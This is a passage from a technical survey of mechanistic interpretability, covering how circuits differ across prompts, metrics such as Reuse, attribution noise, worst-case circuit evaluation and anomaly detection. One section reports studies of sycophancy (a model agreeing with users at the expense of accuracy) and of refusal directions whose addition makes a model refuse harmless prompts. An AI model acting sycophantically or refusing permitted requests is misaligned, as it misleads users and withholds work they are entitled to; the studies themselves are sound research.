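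| Kind of question | Pairs tested | Successful swaps | Random features | Equally influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Characters and authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products and founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings and painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

A swap counts as successful if it works for any of seven combinations of fields, at whatever strength works best. The controls also used the best of several attempts, and the gap between swaps and controls is too large to be explained by choosing the best attempt. The method works less well outside the first two kinds of question.

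The best combination of fields depended mostly on the target state and was often the same for many source states. This could mean that the model recalls some capitals by a different route. But some targets, such as Nevada and Maine, rarely worked, probably because the model already gives their capitals a low probability. Differences in how much probability the model gives the correct capital could also affect which combination works.

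### Comparing wiring instead of features

It is also possible to compare graphs without matching their nodes. Network motif analysis, which comes from systems biology, counts small patterns of connections. One such motif is the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B. The count becomes a score

z = (observed count − mean count in random graphs) / standard deviation in random graphs

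The random graphs keep each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges, and they allow influence only from earlier layers to later ones, as in the model. Each prompt then has a short list of scores, one per motif. Larger graphs tend to give larger scores, so researchers need to rescale the lists before comparing them.

Counting feedforward loops is unlikely to separate many groups, because the residual stream gives most components both direct and indirect routes to later ones. More importantly, motif counts don't depend on what the features represent, so two prompts could have the same counts even if the model used entirely different features on them.

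The structure of an attribution graph may still help predict an outcome. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a method that traces a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, measures the graph's structure, and uses a classifier to predict from those measurements whether the step is correct. If the classifier works, that would show that the graphs of correct and incorrect steps differ in structure, but the difference could arise because harder questions have larger graphs, even if errors have no separate mechanism.

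### Weights that apply to every prompt

In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the connection strength w_ij between features i and j is the same on every prompt if the features interact directly through the residual stream. These strengths form one graph for the whole model, which can be built without combining single-prompt graphs.

The difficulty is that nearly all features have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also weight connections by how often the features are active together. For a set of prompts D, a simple version is

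W_D(i→j) = w_ij × (mean activity of feature i over the prompts in D on which j is active)

Computing W_D separately for two groups would show which connections each group uses. But w_ij is the same for both groups, so any difference in W_D comes from the features' activity. If D contains two unknown groups, W_D averages over both, so it has the same problem as an averaged circuit.

### What the graphs leave out

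The graphs of ADAG and of Birardi and Paulo hold attention weights fixed, as those of Ameisen and colleagues do, so they don't show why heads attend where they do. A neuron that only affects where heads attend gets no attribution and can drop out of the graph.

Holding attention fixed could hide real differences between groups of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the clearest difference that Franco and colleagues found between ABBA and BABA prompts was in the signals that determine which name a head attends to. Graphs with fixed attention leave those signals out. Arora and colleagues suggest adding a third list to each neuron's profile, for its effects on attention, but haven't yet done so. Interventions can partly capture what the graphs miss. Birardi and Paulo let attention change during their swaps, so their success rates include effects on attention that the graphs don't show.

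ADAG also ignores the beginning-of-sequence token. In later layers, most of a neuron's input attribution goes to this token, probably because attention heads attend to it when they have nothing else to copy. Leaving it out makes the profiles easier to read, but they then cover less than half of the attribution in those layers.

### Groups of prompts in refusal and sycophancy

Researchers have also compared groups of prompts for safety-relevant behaviours, mainly using directions in the residual stream instead of attribution graphs. Two studies from 2026 start with categories the researchers chose, so they test proposed groups and don't discover new ones.

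In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of prompts that models tend to decline, for reasons ranging from safety to missing information. For each set, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on the declined ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. They formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The researchers subtracted the same harmless average for most of the directions, which by itself makes the directions more alike, so the underlying differences may be larger.

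Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more often, including on harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how the model phrased its refusals. Removing the safety direction affected safety refusals much more than refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests, so the second kind probably depends on something else as well. Testing only by adding directions would have made refusal look like one mechanism with several styles.

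In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave 948 situations to Gemma-2-9B and used instructions to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. K-means clustering separated the model's internal states perfectly by type of sycophancy, while a language model that read only the answers identified the type 57.8% of the time.

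The perfect clusters are weak evidence of three mechanisms, because the instructions differed and the internal states may only reflect which one the model received. The researchers therefore also tested situations without such instructions, and a classifier trained on the internal states still identified the type 96.7% of the time. The text of those situations also differs, so the classifier could be relying on their content.

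Jain and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same attention heads for all three types of agreement, even though its internal states for the three are easy to tell apart. Of the 96 heads they tested individually, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two types, and none mattered specifically for either of the others. Removing the most important of the 26 together had less than 5% of the effect of removing the whole layer.

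## How much single-prompt circuits agree with one another

Another way to look for differences between prompts is to trace a circuit for each one and count how many units recur across the circuits. If every prompt relies on the same units, it is less likely that some group of prompts has its own mechanism. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often units recurred in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks: IOI, addition, true-or-false logic, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. The amount of recurrence depended mostly on the size of the units.

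### Consensus circuits and Reuse

For each prompt i, Li and Subramani scored every unit and kept the top 10% as the circuit Cᵢ. The consensus circuit S_P contains every unit that appears in at least P% of the N single-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse@P = (|S_P ∩ C₁| / |C₁| + … + |S_P ∩ C_N| / |C_N|) / N

If every circuit has 100 units and an average of 80 of them are in the consensus circuit, Reuse is 80%.

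The researchers used coarse units, which were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), and fine units, which were single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They scored the units with EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal passed back through the layers by rules like those behind SpRAy's relevance maps.

They also tested whether a consensus circuit is specific to its task. They set all its units to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on that task, then subtracted the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits instead. A difference near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than another task's circuit does. These are the results at P = 50%:

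| Units | Scoring method | Median Reuse | Average specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

### Why the size of the unit matters

Suppose a model works out 47 + 63 and 12 + 25 by the same three steps, in MLP blocks 5, 10 and 15. The numbers differ, so different neurons are active in each block. The two circuits are identical if the units are blocks, but have nothing in common if the units are neurons. Now suppose a question about the capital of France also needs blocks 5, 10 and 15. Its circuit of blocks matches the other two, even though the model is doing a different computation.

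The specificity results suggest that this happens in real models. Removing one task's circuit of heads and blocks hurt another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG consensus circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. If a method can barely separate addition from science questions, high agreement among addition prompts is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

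In the two Gemma models, high agreement is almost unavoidable. A circuit with 10% of the components has 24 units. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks, and each model has only 26 MLP blocks. Even if the search picked 24 of the 26 at random for each prompt, every block would appear in about 92% of the circuits, and Reuse at P = 50% would be 100%.

Finer units separated groups of prompts better in Franco and colleagues' traces, but neurons can also separate prompts that the model handles in the same way, like the two sums above. The few neurons that recur are specific to their task, except on IOI, where removing them left accuracy unchanged.

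A follow-up test on IOI in Gemma-2-2B, with sparse autoencoder features as the units, suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Each prompt's own set was at least four times as large as the recurring set, which could account for some of the difference. Still, the units that prompts have in common may reflect their shared wording rather than the mechanism that produces the answer.

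### Why Reuse cannot detect groups

Reuse compares each circuit with a consensus, not with the other circuits, so it can miss even perfectly separate groups. In these invented sets of prompts, each group uses its own neurons and all circuits are the same size:

| Set of prompts | Reuse at P = 50% |
|---|---|
| One group | 100% |
| Two groups, half of the prompts each | 100% |
| Two groups, 60% and 40% of the prompts | 60% |
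| Three groups, a third of the prompts each | 0% |
| No groups; each circuit is a random third of one pool of neurons | 0% |

With two equal groups, every neuron appears in exactly half of the circuits, so the consensus circuit contains both groups' neurons and covers every prompt completely. With three equal groups, every neuron appears in only a third of the circuits, so the consensus circuit is empty. It is also empty when there are no groups and each circuit is a random third of a common pool. Lowering P to 30% would raise both of the last two rows to 100%, so changing the threshold doesn't distinguish them.

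The similarities between pairs of circuits distinguish these cases. With three equal groups, about a third of the pairs have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and the rest have 0. With random thirds, every pair has a similarity of about 0.2. A median Reuse of 3.9% for neurons is compatible with several distinct groups, a gradual spread, or noise, and pairwise similarities could help determine which it is.

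Changes in Reuse are equally ambiguous. Li and Subramani measured Reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. At P = 95%, Reuse for heads and blocks was 44% to 67% across the tasks early in training, then fell to between 0% and 26% for most of the rest. The model may have begun to process different prompts differently, but small differences in the ranking of units could also lower Reuse.

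### How much of the disagreement is noise

Single-prompt circuits can also differ because the scores are inaccurate. On the same prompt, EAP-IG and RelP scores for heads and blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' consensus circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

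Some of this comes from how the methods work rather than from noise. RelP computes its signal on the counterfactual prompt, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the counterfactual and the original, so a unit could really matter more under one method than the other. EAP-IG also selects so many MLP blocks that its circuits for different tasks are bound to overlap. Still, a group of prompts that only one method finds may well be a product of that method.

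Méloux and colleagues measured how much variation the approximation adds to the real variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean with exact patching, but often larger than the mean with plain EAP. Some of the difference between two prompts' EAP scores therefore comes from the approximation rather than the model.

Averaging over prompts reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Méloux and colleagues reran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561, close to the split-half value that Rai and colleagues found. Circuits from paraphrased prompts were more alike, at 0.799. Resampling thus changed the circuits more than rewording did, so a difference between the circuits for two wordings isn't enough to show that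 the model processes them by different mechanisms.

In GPT-2 small, the distribution of similarities between resampled circuits sometimes had more than one peak. The researchers suggest that several circuits may fit the scores equally well, or that a few edges near the cutoff may be included in some circuits and not others. A dataset with two groups of prompts could also produce multiple peaks if the samples contained different proportions of each group. Comparing these proportions with the resulting circuits would help to distinguish between the explanations.

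Changing the settings produced even lower similarities, down to 0.071 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. That figure compares IOI circuits with 9 and 6 edges, and circuits of this size disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low similarity may be weak evidence about the model. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should reach an average similarity of 0.8 under resampling before researchers call it stable. They also caution that instability doesn't prove that no unique circuit exists, since better estimates or more data might reduce it.

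Random error makes circuits differ but doesn't sort the prompts into groups. Errors that depend on wording are a bigger problem because they can create false groups. For example, gradient scores can miss a head's effect when its attention weight is close to 1. If one sentence template pushes the weight that high and another doesn't, the scores could form two distinct clusters even though the head does the same job in both templates.

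### Borrowing circuits from other prompts

Using one prompt's circuit on another prompt can test whether their circuits differ because of noise. Wu and Barez (2025) did this in *Query Circuits* while looking for "query circuits", which explain a model's answer to a single prompt. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit found from one prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit of the same size found by averaging over the dataset recovered about 65% of performance on the whole dataset.

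Their solution, Best-of-N sampling, works as follows:

1. Write up to nine paraphrases of the prompt. For IOI, the researchers simply took nine other IOI prompts.
2. Score the edges separately on the original prompt and on each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit from each set of scores.
4. Test every circuit on the original prompt and keep the most faithful one.

Wu and Barez score circuits by 1 − |1 − f|, where f is the usual faithfulness, and set negative scores to 0, so that circuits don't gain credit for overshooting. A circuit with f = 1.2 scores 0.8, the same as one with f = 0.8.

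On multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Best-of-N circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges scored about 0.6. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 52% of the edges to match that. Picking the best of ten circuits by score favours the method, as with best-of-K faithfulness, but this can't explain the whole gain, because the best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 at small sizes.

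A circuit from another prompt can describe the model's behaviour on a prompt better than the prompt's own circuit does. That is hard to explain if the two circuits differ because the model processes the prompts by different mechanisms. Averaging the edge scores over the original and its paraphrases did no better than using the original alone, possibly because it gave less weight to edges that only the original needs. So the method works by selecting a circuit that happens to perform well, and it doesn't show which edges the paraphrases have in common.

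Wu and Barez compared seven IOI circuits of 500 edges each, one averaged over 1,000 prompts and six from single prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas seven random circuits of that size would almost certainly share none. Wu and Barez take this as preliminary evidence of a common mechanism with variations around it. Some of the shared edges could process the IOI template, like the recurring features in Gemma, so the overlap doesn't show whether the model finds the name in the same way on ABBA and BABA prompts.

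### Thresholds and dictionaries

Even a single attribution graph gives different circuits if researchers prune it differently. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each prompt's graph with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. Circuits from the same graph had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The low overlap is partly deliberate, because Parekh chose combinations that would not just produce smaller and larger versions of one circuit.

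For each edge e, Parekh defines a stability score:

s(e) = number of prunings that keep e / number of prunings

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Other edges that score at least 0.5 are possible alternatives, and Parekh treats the rest as noise. To test the core, Parekh copied the activity of its nodes from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer 57% as far as copying every node that survived at least one pruning. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

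Comparing only the core edges of different prompts would remove one source of false differences, the choice of pruning threshold. The consensus is over prunings of one graph, so unlike a consensus over prompts, it wouldn't discard edges merely because few prompts use them. But a core edge could still come from an error in the attribution scores or from the particular set of features in the graph.

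In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that average Reuse at P = 50% was 17.3% for sparse autoencoder features and 9.4% for neurons. When they switched to a dictionary with four times as many features, Reuse stayed about the same on two of the three tasks they tested and fell slightly on the third. Dictionary size therefore doesn't seem to explain the low agreement between prompts, though the same prompts might still form different groups under another dictionary.

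### Heads that different prompts share

Some components play the same role across very different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that only give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). The researchers converted each attention head's output directly into the words it promotes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 promotes words such as "cities" on both prompts. They call such heads lexical task heads because the words they promote describe the task instead of giving the answer.

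Across 17 tasks, the two styles of prompt shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads. The criterion is lenient, because a head counts for a style if one of its top ten words is on a list of task words for at least 10% of the prompts. A shared head may therefore have no task word in its top ten on most prompts. The figure also covers only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it excludes any that the model got wrong because it handled them differently.

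The better evidence is causal. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activity from one style of prompt and copied it into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't state the task. Activity from either style raised accuracy by similar amounts, while activity from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so on some tasks other parts of the model account for most of it.

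The heads also help explain why the same model succeeds with one wording and fails with another. They were more active on prompts the model answered correctly, and amplifying them corrected some of the failures. Two wordings can therefore lead to different answers because the same mechanism is more active for one than for the other. Clustering could easily split such prompts into two groups according to how active the mechanism is.

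Other heads give very different results for the same two prompting styles, examples and instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for heads whose average activity makes the model perform a task when the prompt gives no useful information about the task. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B, including the instruction-tuned version that Yang and colleagues studied. Four is still about ten times the overlap expected if both sets were picked at random from the model's 1,024 heads.

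Some of the difference may come from the method, because Davidson and colleagues made the uninformative prompts differently for the two styles. They shuffled the answers in example prompts and replaced instructions with unrelated text. But the heads were also only partly interchangeable. Heads found with instructions were mostly better at extracting the task from example prompts than heads found with examples were at extracting it from instructions, much like the one-way transfer between variants. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two styles use partly overlapping mechanisms.

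The two findings are compatible if the model works out the task in different ways but then represents it in a common form. Yang and colleagues expect something like this, because an instruction names the task, while the model has to infer it from a list of examples. The two prompt styles would then form separate groups while the model is working out the task and a single group afterwards.

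## Searching for prompts on which a circuit fails

If a circuit lacks a mechanism that only some prompts need, it should fail on those prompts, so researchers can look for groups by searching for failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proposed judging a circuit by the prompts on which it performs worst instead of by its average performance. Rai and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they tested transfer to variants chosen in advance, whereas a search doesn't need predefined groups. However, a circuit can also fail because of how the test switches off the rest of the model.

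### Measuring the worst cases

The method uses resample ablation, a form of activation patching that gives everything outside the circuit its values from a run on another prompt from the same task. For an original prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x′, this produces a probability for every possible next token. The researchers compare these probabilities with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

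D = Σ M(t) · ln(M(t) / C(t)), summed over all tokens t

M(t) is the probability the full model gives token t on prompt x, and C(t) is the probability the circuit gives it. The divergence D is zero if the model and circuit agree completely. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 means 0.6%.

The researchers then look at the highest divergences. The maximum is an unstable measure, because it can only rise as they sample more pairs of prompts. A high percentile is steadier, and they worked out how many samples it takes to bound one. Sort n independent samples from lowest to highest and take the value at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin and ⌈…⌉ means rounding up. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true p-th percentile is

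F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

F(k; n, p) is the binomial probability of at most k successes in n tries, when each succeeds with probability p.

For example, with a margin of 0.005 and 1,049 samples, the bound on the 99th percentile (p = 0.99) is the 1,044th value, or the sixth highest, because 0.995 × 1,049 is 1,043.8. This bound is too low only if five or fewer samples come from the worst 1% of cases. The expected number is 10.5, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%, so the bound holds with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder formula, would require 59,915 samples for the same guarantee.

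The bound on the 99th percentile doesn't limit how badly the circuit does on the remaining 1% of cases. If the model uses a separate mechanism on one prompt in a thousand, the 99th percentile could look fine even if the circuit fails on all of those prompts.

### Three circuits on a million pairs

The researchers tested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit and circuits for two other tasks. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model reads a Python function and the start of its documentation and must name the next parameter. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should choose a number above 94.

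For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 original prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts. The resulting million pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. Counting them as 1,000 independent samples still gives 93% confidence in the bound on the 99th percentile, with the same margin.

In this test the two prompts could differ in almost anything the template allows. An appendix repeats it with the stricter pairings of the original studies, on a million independently drawn pairs. For IOI, the two prompts then have the same place and object, and for greater-than the same event and century. These are the divergences:

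| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Most of the divergence in the main test comes from the free pairing. With the original pairings, the mean divergence is about nine times smaller for IOI and 26 times smaller for greater-than. The researchers defend free pairing because, in the published explanation of the IOI circuit, the place and object are not used to find the name. If that explanation were complete, changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. It does do harm, so something outside the circuit responds to them, but this doesn't show that the model has a second way of finding the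 name.

The original pairings also leave some extreme cases. The worst IOI pair is 15 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 5.6 under free pairing.

### What the worst prompts have in common

Six of the ten worst IOI pairs under free pairing involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when the prompt contains a romantic object. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace" in the highest percentiles, although it also did badly on some other objects.

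The ten pairs aren't very varied, since four have the same original prompt, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and five have the same counterfactual prompt. With the original pairings, where both prompts mention the same object, eight of the ten worst pairs listed still involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, so the link to romantic objects doesn't depend on mismatched objects. The dataset has only eight objects, so chance would produce about four such pairs.

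In all ten of those pairs, the full model gives the right name and the circuit gives the repeated one. Some of these failures may be artifacts of the test. One original prompt opens with "Stephen and Jacob" and has Jacob give a necklace, and its counterfactual opens with "Jacob and Kelly". "Jacob" is therefore in the position where the circuit should find "Stephen", and the components outside the circuit may be supplying the wrong name. Three of the five worst pairs have a similar coincidence.

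The counterfactual prompt matters even more in the docstring task. Seven of the ten worst pairs under free pairing have the same counterfactual prompt, a function called "image" with a parameter called "file". The circuit's top answer was "file" in all seven, although none of the original functions has a parameter with that name. Something outside the circuit evidently affects the answer strongly, but these cases show how the model processes the "image" prompt, not that it processes the seven original prompts unusually.

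The greater-than failures have a simpler explanation. A dispute that began in 1694 can end in only five later years of that century, while one that began in 1601 can end in 98. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over the valid years, and a counterfactual prompt with the starting year 1601 makes the circuit spread its probability evenly over those 98 years instead. The divergence would be ln(98/5), or 2.98, for 1694 and ln(98/79), or 0.22, for 1620, which has 79 valid endings. This calculation produces the large difference without assuming a different mechanism. In the real data, the ten worst cases under free pairing do have late starting years, and the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all of them.

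With the original pairings, the worst greater-than cases are round years instead. For 1520, the model ranks 30, 25 and 40 highest, while the circuit ranks 21, 23 and 22 highest. All of these are valid, and the divergence is at most 0.60. The full model seems to have a bias toward round numbers that the circuit lacks.

### From a failure to a second mechanism

Because every original prompt meets every counterfactual in the free-pairing test, the data can show which of the two is responsible. Here are invented divergences for three of each:

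| Original prompt | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.7 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 10 | 7.3 |

The three highest values all involve counterfactual 3, so a list of the worst pairs would include prompts A and B. Only prompt C fails with every counterfactual, so it is the only one worth following up.

A persistent failure is still only a lead. To show that a set of failing prompts is a mechanistic subpopulation, researchers would need to:

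1. Check that prompts with a similar spread of likely answers, on which the model is equally confident, do not fail as well.
2. Find which omitted components restore the model's behaviour, and confirm the result on new prompts.
3. Show that those components matter much less on prompts where the circuit already works.
4. Find circuits for both sets and test them on each other's prompts. (Clustering the failing prompts by their edge attributions could first show whether they form more than one set.)

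### A failure that reused the same heads

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) designed prompts to make the IOI circuit fail. The published explanation of the circuit relies on only one name being repeated. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat both names, for example by adding "Mary was happy" just before John gives Mary the drink. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time.

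| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit failed to match the model because it did the task better than the model does. In the full model, several heads respond to both repeated names and partly suppress the correct one, "Mary". The circuit includes paths to those heads only from the second "John", because that is the only repeated name in an ordinary prompt. With the other paths switched off, the heads get no signal that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit strongly suppresses "John".

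The researchers then searched for new circuits on the new prompts and found all 26 of the original heads again. The DoubleIO circuit adds only ten edges to the original 110, and these carry the same kind of signal from the second "Mary". The TripleIO circuit adds twenty. The ratio of 2.59 therefore came from the same heads receiving input from more places, even though it looks like clear evidence of a different mechanism. The new circuits recover a little under 80% of the model's logit difference, so other components may also contribute.

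### Restoring what the circuit lacks

Another good place to look for failures is among the prompts the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. They tested four IOI circuits, setting the components outside each circuit to their average values. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of all the prompts, so measuring overall agreement can't detect the problem.

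Zhang and colleagues tested whether most errors were answers the model preferred so narrowly that any small disturbance would reverse them. They matched each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. Wang and colleagues' circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. In several tests on science questions with other models, however, matching removed much of the gap.

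They next searched for attention heads to add back at particular positions in the sentence. Making 63 such additions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random sets of additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

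The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, partly because of the object in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from "snack", they corrected 107 of the 137 errors. Most of these corrections (68) disappeared when they held fixed the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. Information about the object therefore seems to weaken that step on some prompts, which fits the earlier finding that the circuit's worst failures depend on the object.

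This is much better evidence of a missing computation than a large divergence is, but it doesn't yet show that these prompts form a separate group. The restored heads feed into the heads already in the circuit, and the tracing covered only the 137 errors. The object may influence the choice of name on every prompt and change the answer only when the two names are nearly tied. Measuring the same influence on prompts the model gets right would help settle whether it does.

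### Statistical tests of a whole circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into formal tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts (40% to 60% in their tests).
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
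- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small model passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than most random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

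A circuit that is missing a mechanism would fail the independence test, because the rest of the model could still do the task on some prompts. A circuit would also fail if the model had backup components that do the same job.

The equivalence test can miss groups because it counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the model. Suppose a circuit scores well above the model on every ABBA prompt and well below it on every BABA prompt. On an equal mixture, the circuit scores higher on exactly half the prompts, so it passes. Running the test separately on each name order would reveal the difference, but researchers would first have to suspect that name order matters.

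### Guarantees and guided searches

However many prompts researchers sample, they can miss a failure. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model throughout a region of inputs. For every input z in the region Z, they require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and δ is the largest difference allowed. They join a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same input, then use a verification program to bound the difference between the outputs. A greedy search removes one component at a time and keeps the removal only if the program can still prove the bound. A similar procedure covers every value that the components outside the circuit could take as the input varies over a region, so the result doesn't depend on a few chosen counterfactuals.

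They compared these circuits with ones that the same search found by checking sampled inputs:

| Image dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Average time, sampled | Average time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
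| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proven circuits are only slightly larger, but they take thousands of times longer to find, even for small image classifiers. Each proof also covers only a small neighbourhood around a particular image. For text, a small change to a token's embedding usually doesn't produce another real token, so a proof about such a neighbourhood would provide little information about other prompts. The proofs also cover only outputs. A proof would rule out a failure in the region, but the circuit could still contain two mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits did.

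*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. Across 40 random seeds, its circuits for 100 image classes had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.973. This stability could make small groups harder to find, because the circuit can't include an edge that would drop out when a few examples are removed.

Searches could also be more targeted than random sampling. Zhang and colleagues used gradients to choose which heads to test, though they were looking for missing components rather than failing prompts. Language-model agents could propose unusual prompts and test them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built agents for the related task of explaining what each component of a known circuit does. The agents form a hypothesis,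 write code to test it and revise it if the test fails. On 84 small circuits with known answers, the best agent chose the correct role, out of five, for 79% of components. The stronger agents made most of their mistakes in testing hypotheses rather than forming them. An agent that searched for failing prompts would face the same problem, since it would have to rule out counterfactual prompts and close calls as causes of the failures.

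A search for failures should look for sets of prompts, because a single prompt is weak evidence about a circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can agree with the model on one prompt while computing a very different function on other prompts. Adding edges can also worsen the circuit's fit on that one prompt while bringing it closer to the model overall.

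### Flagging a single prompt

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a trusted set, a collection of prompts on which researchers believe the model works normally, and asks whether the model is processing a new prompt in an unusual way. It doesn't need a circuit. An early version appears in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which describes each prompt by a list of numbers v read from the model's layers. It fits a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the trusted prompts, then measures how far a new prompt lies from them:

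d = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

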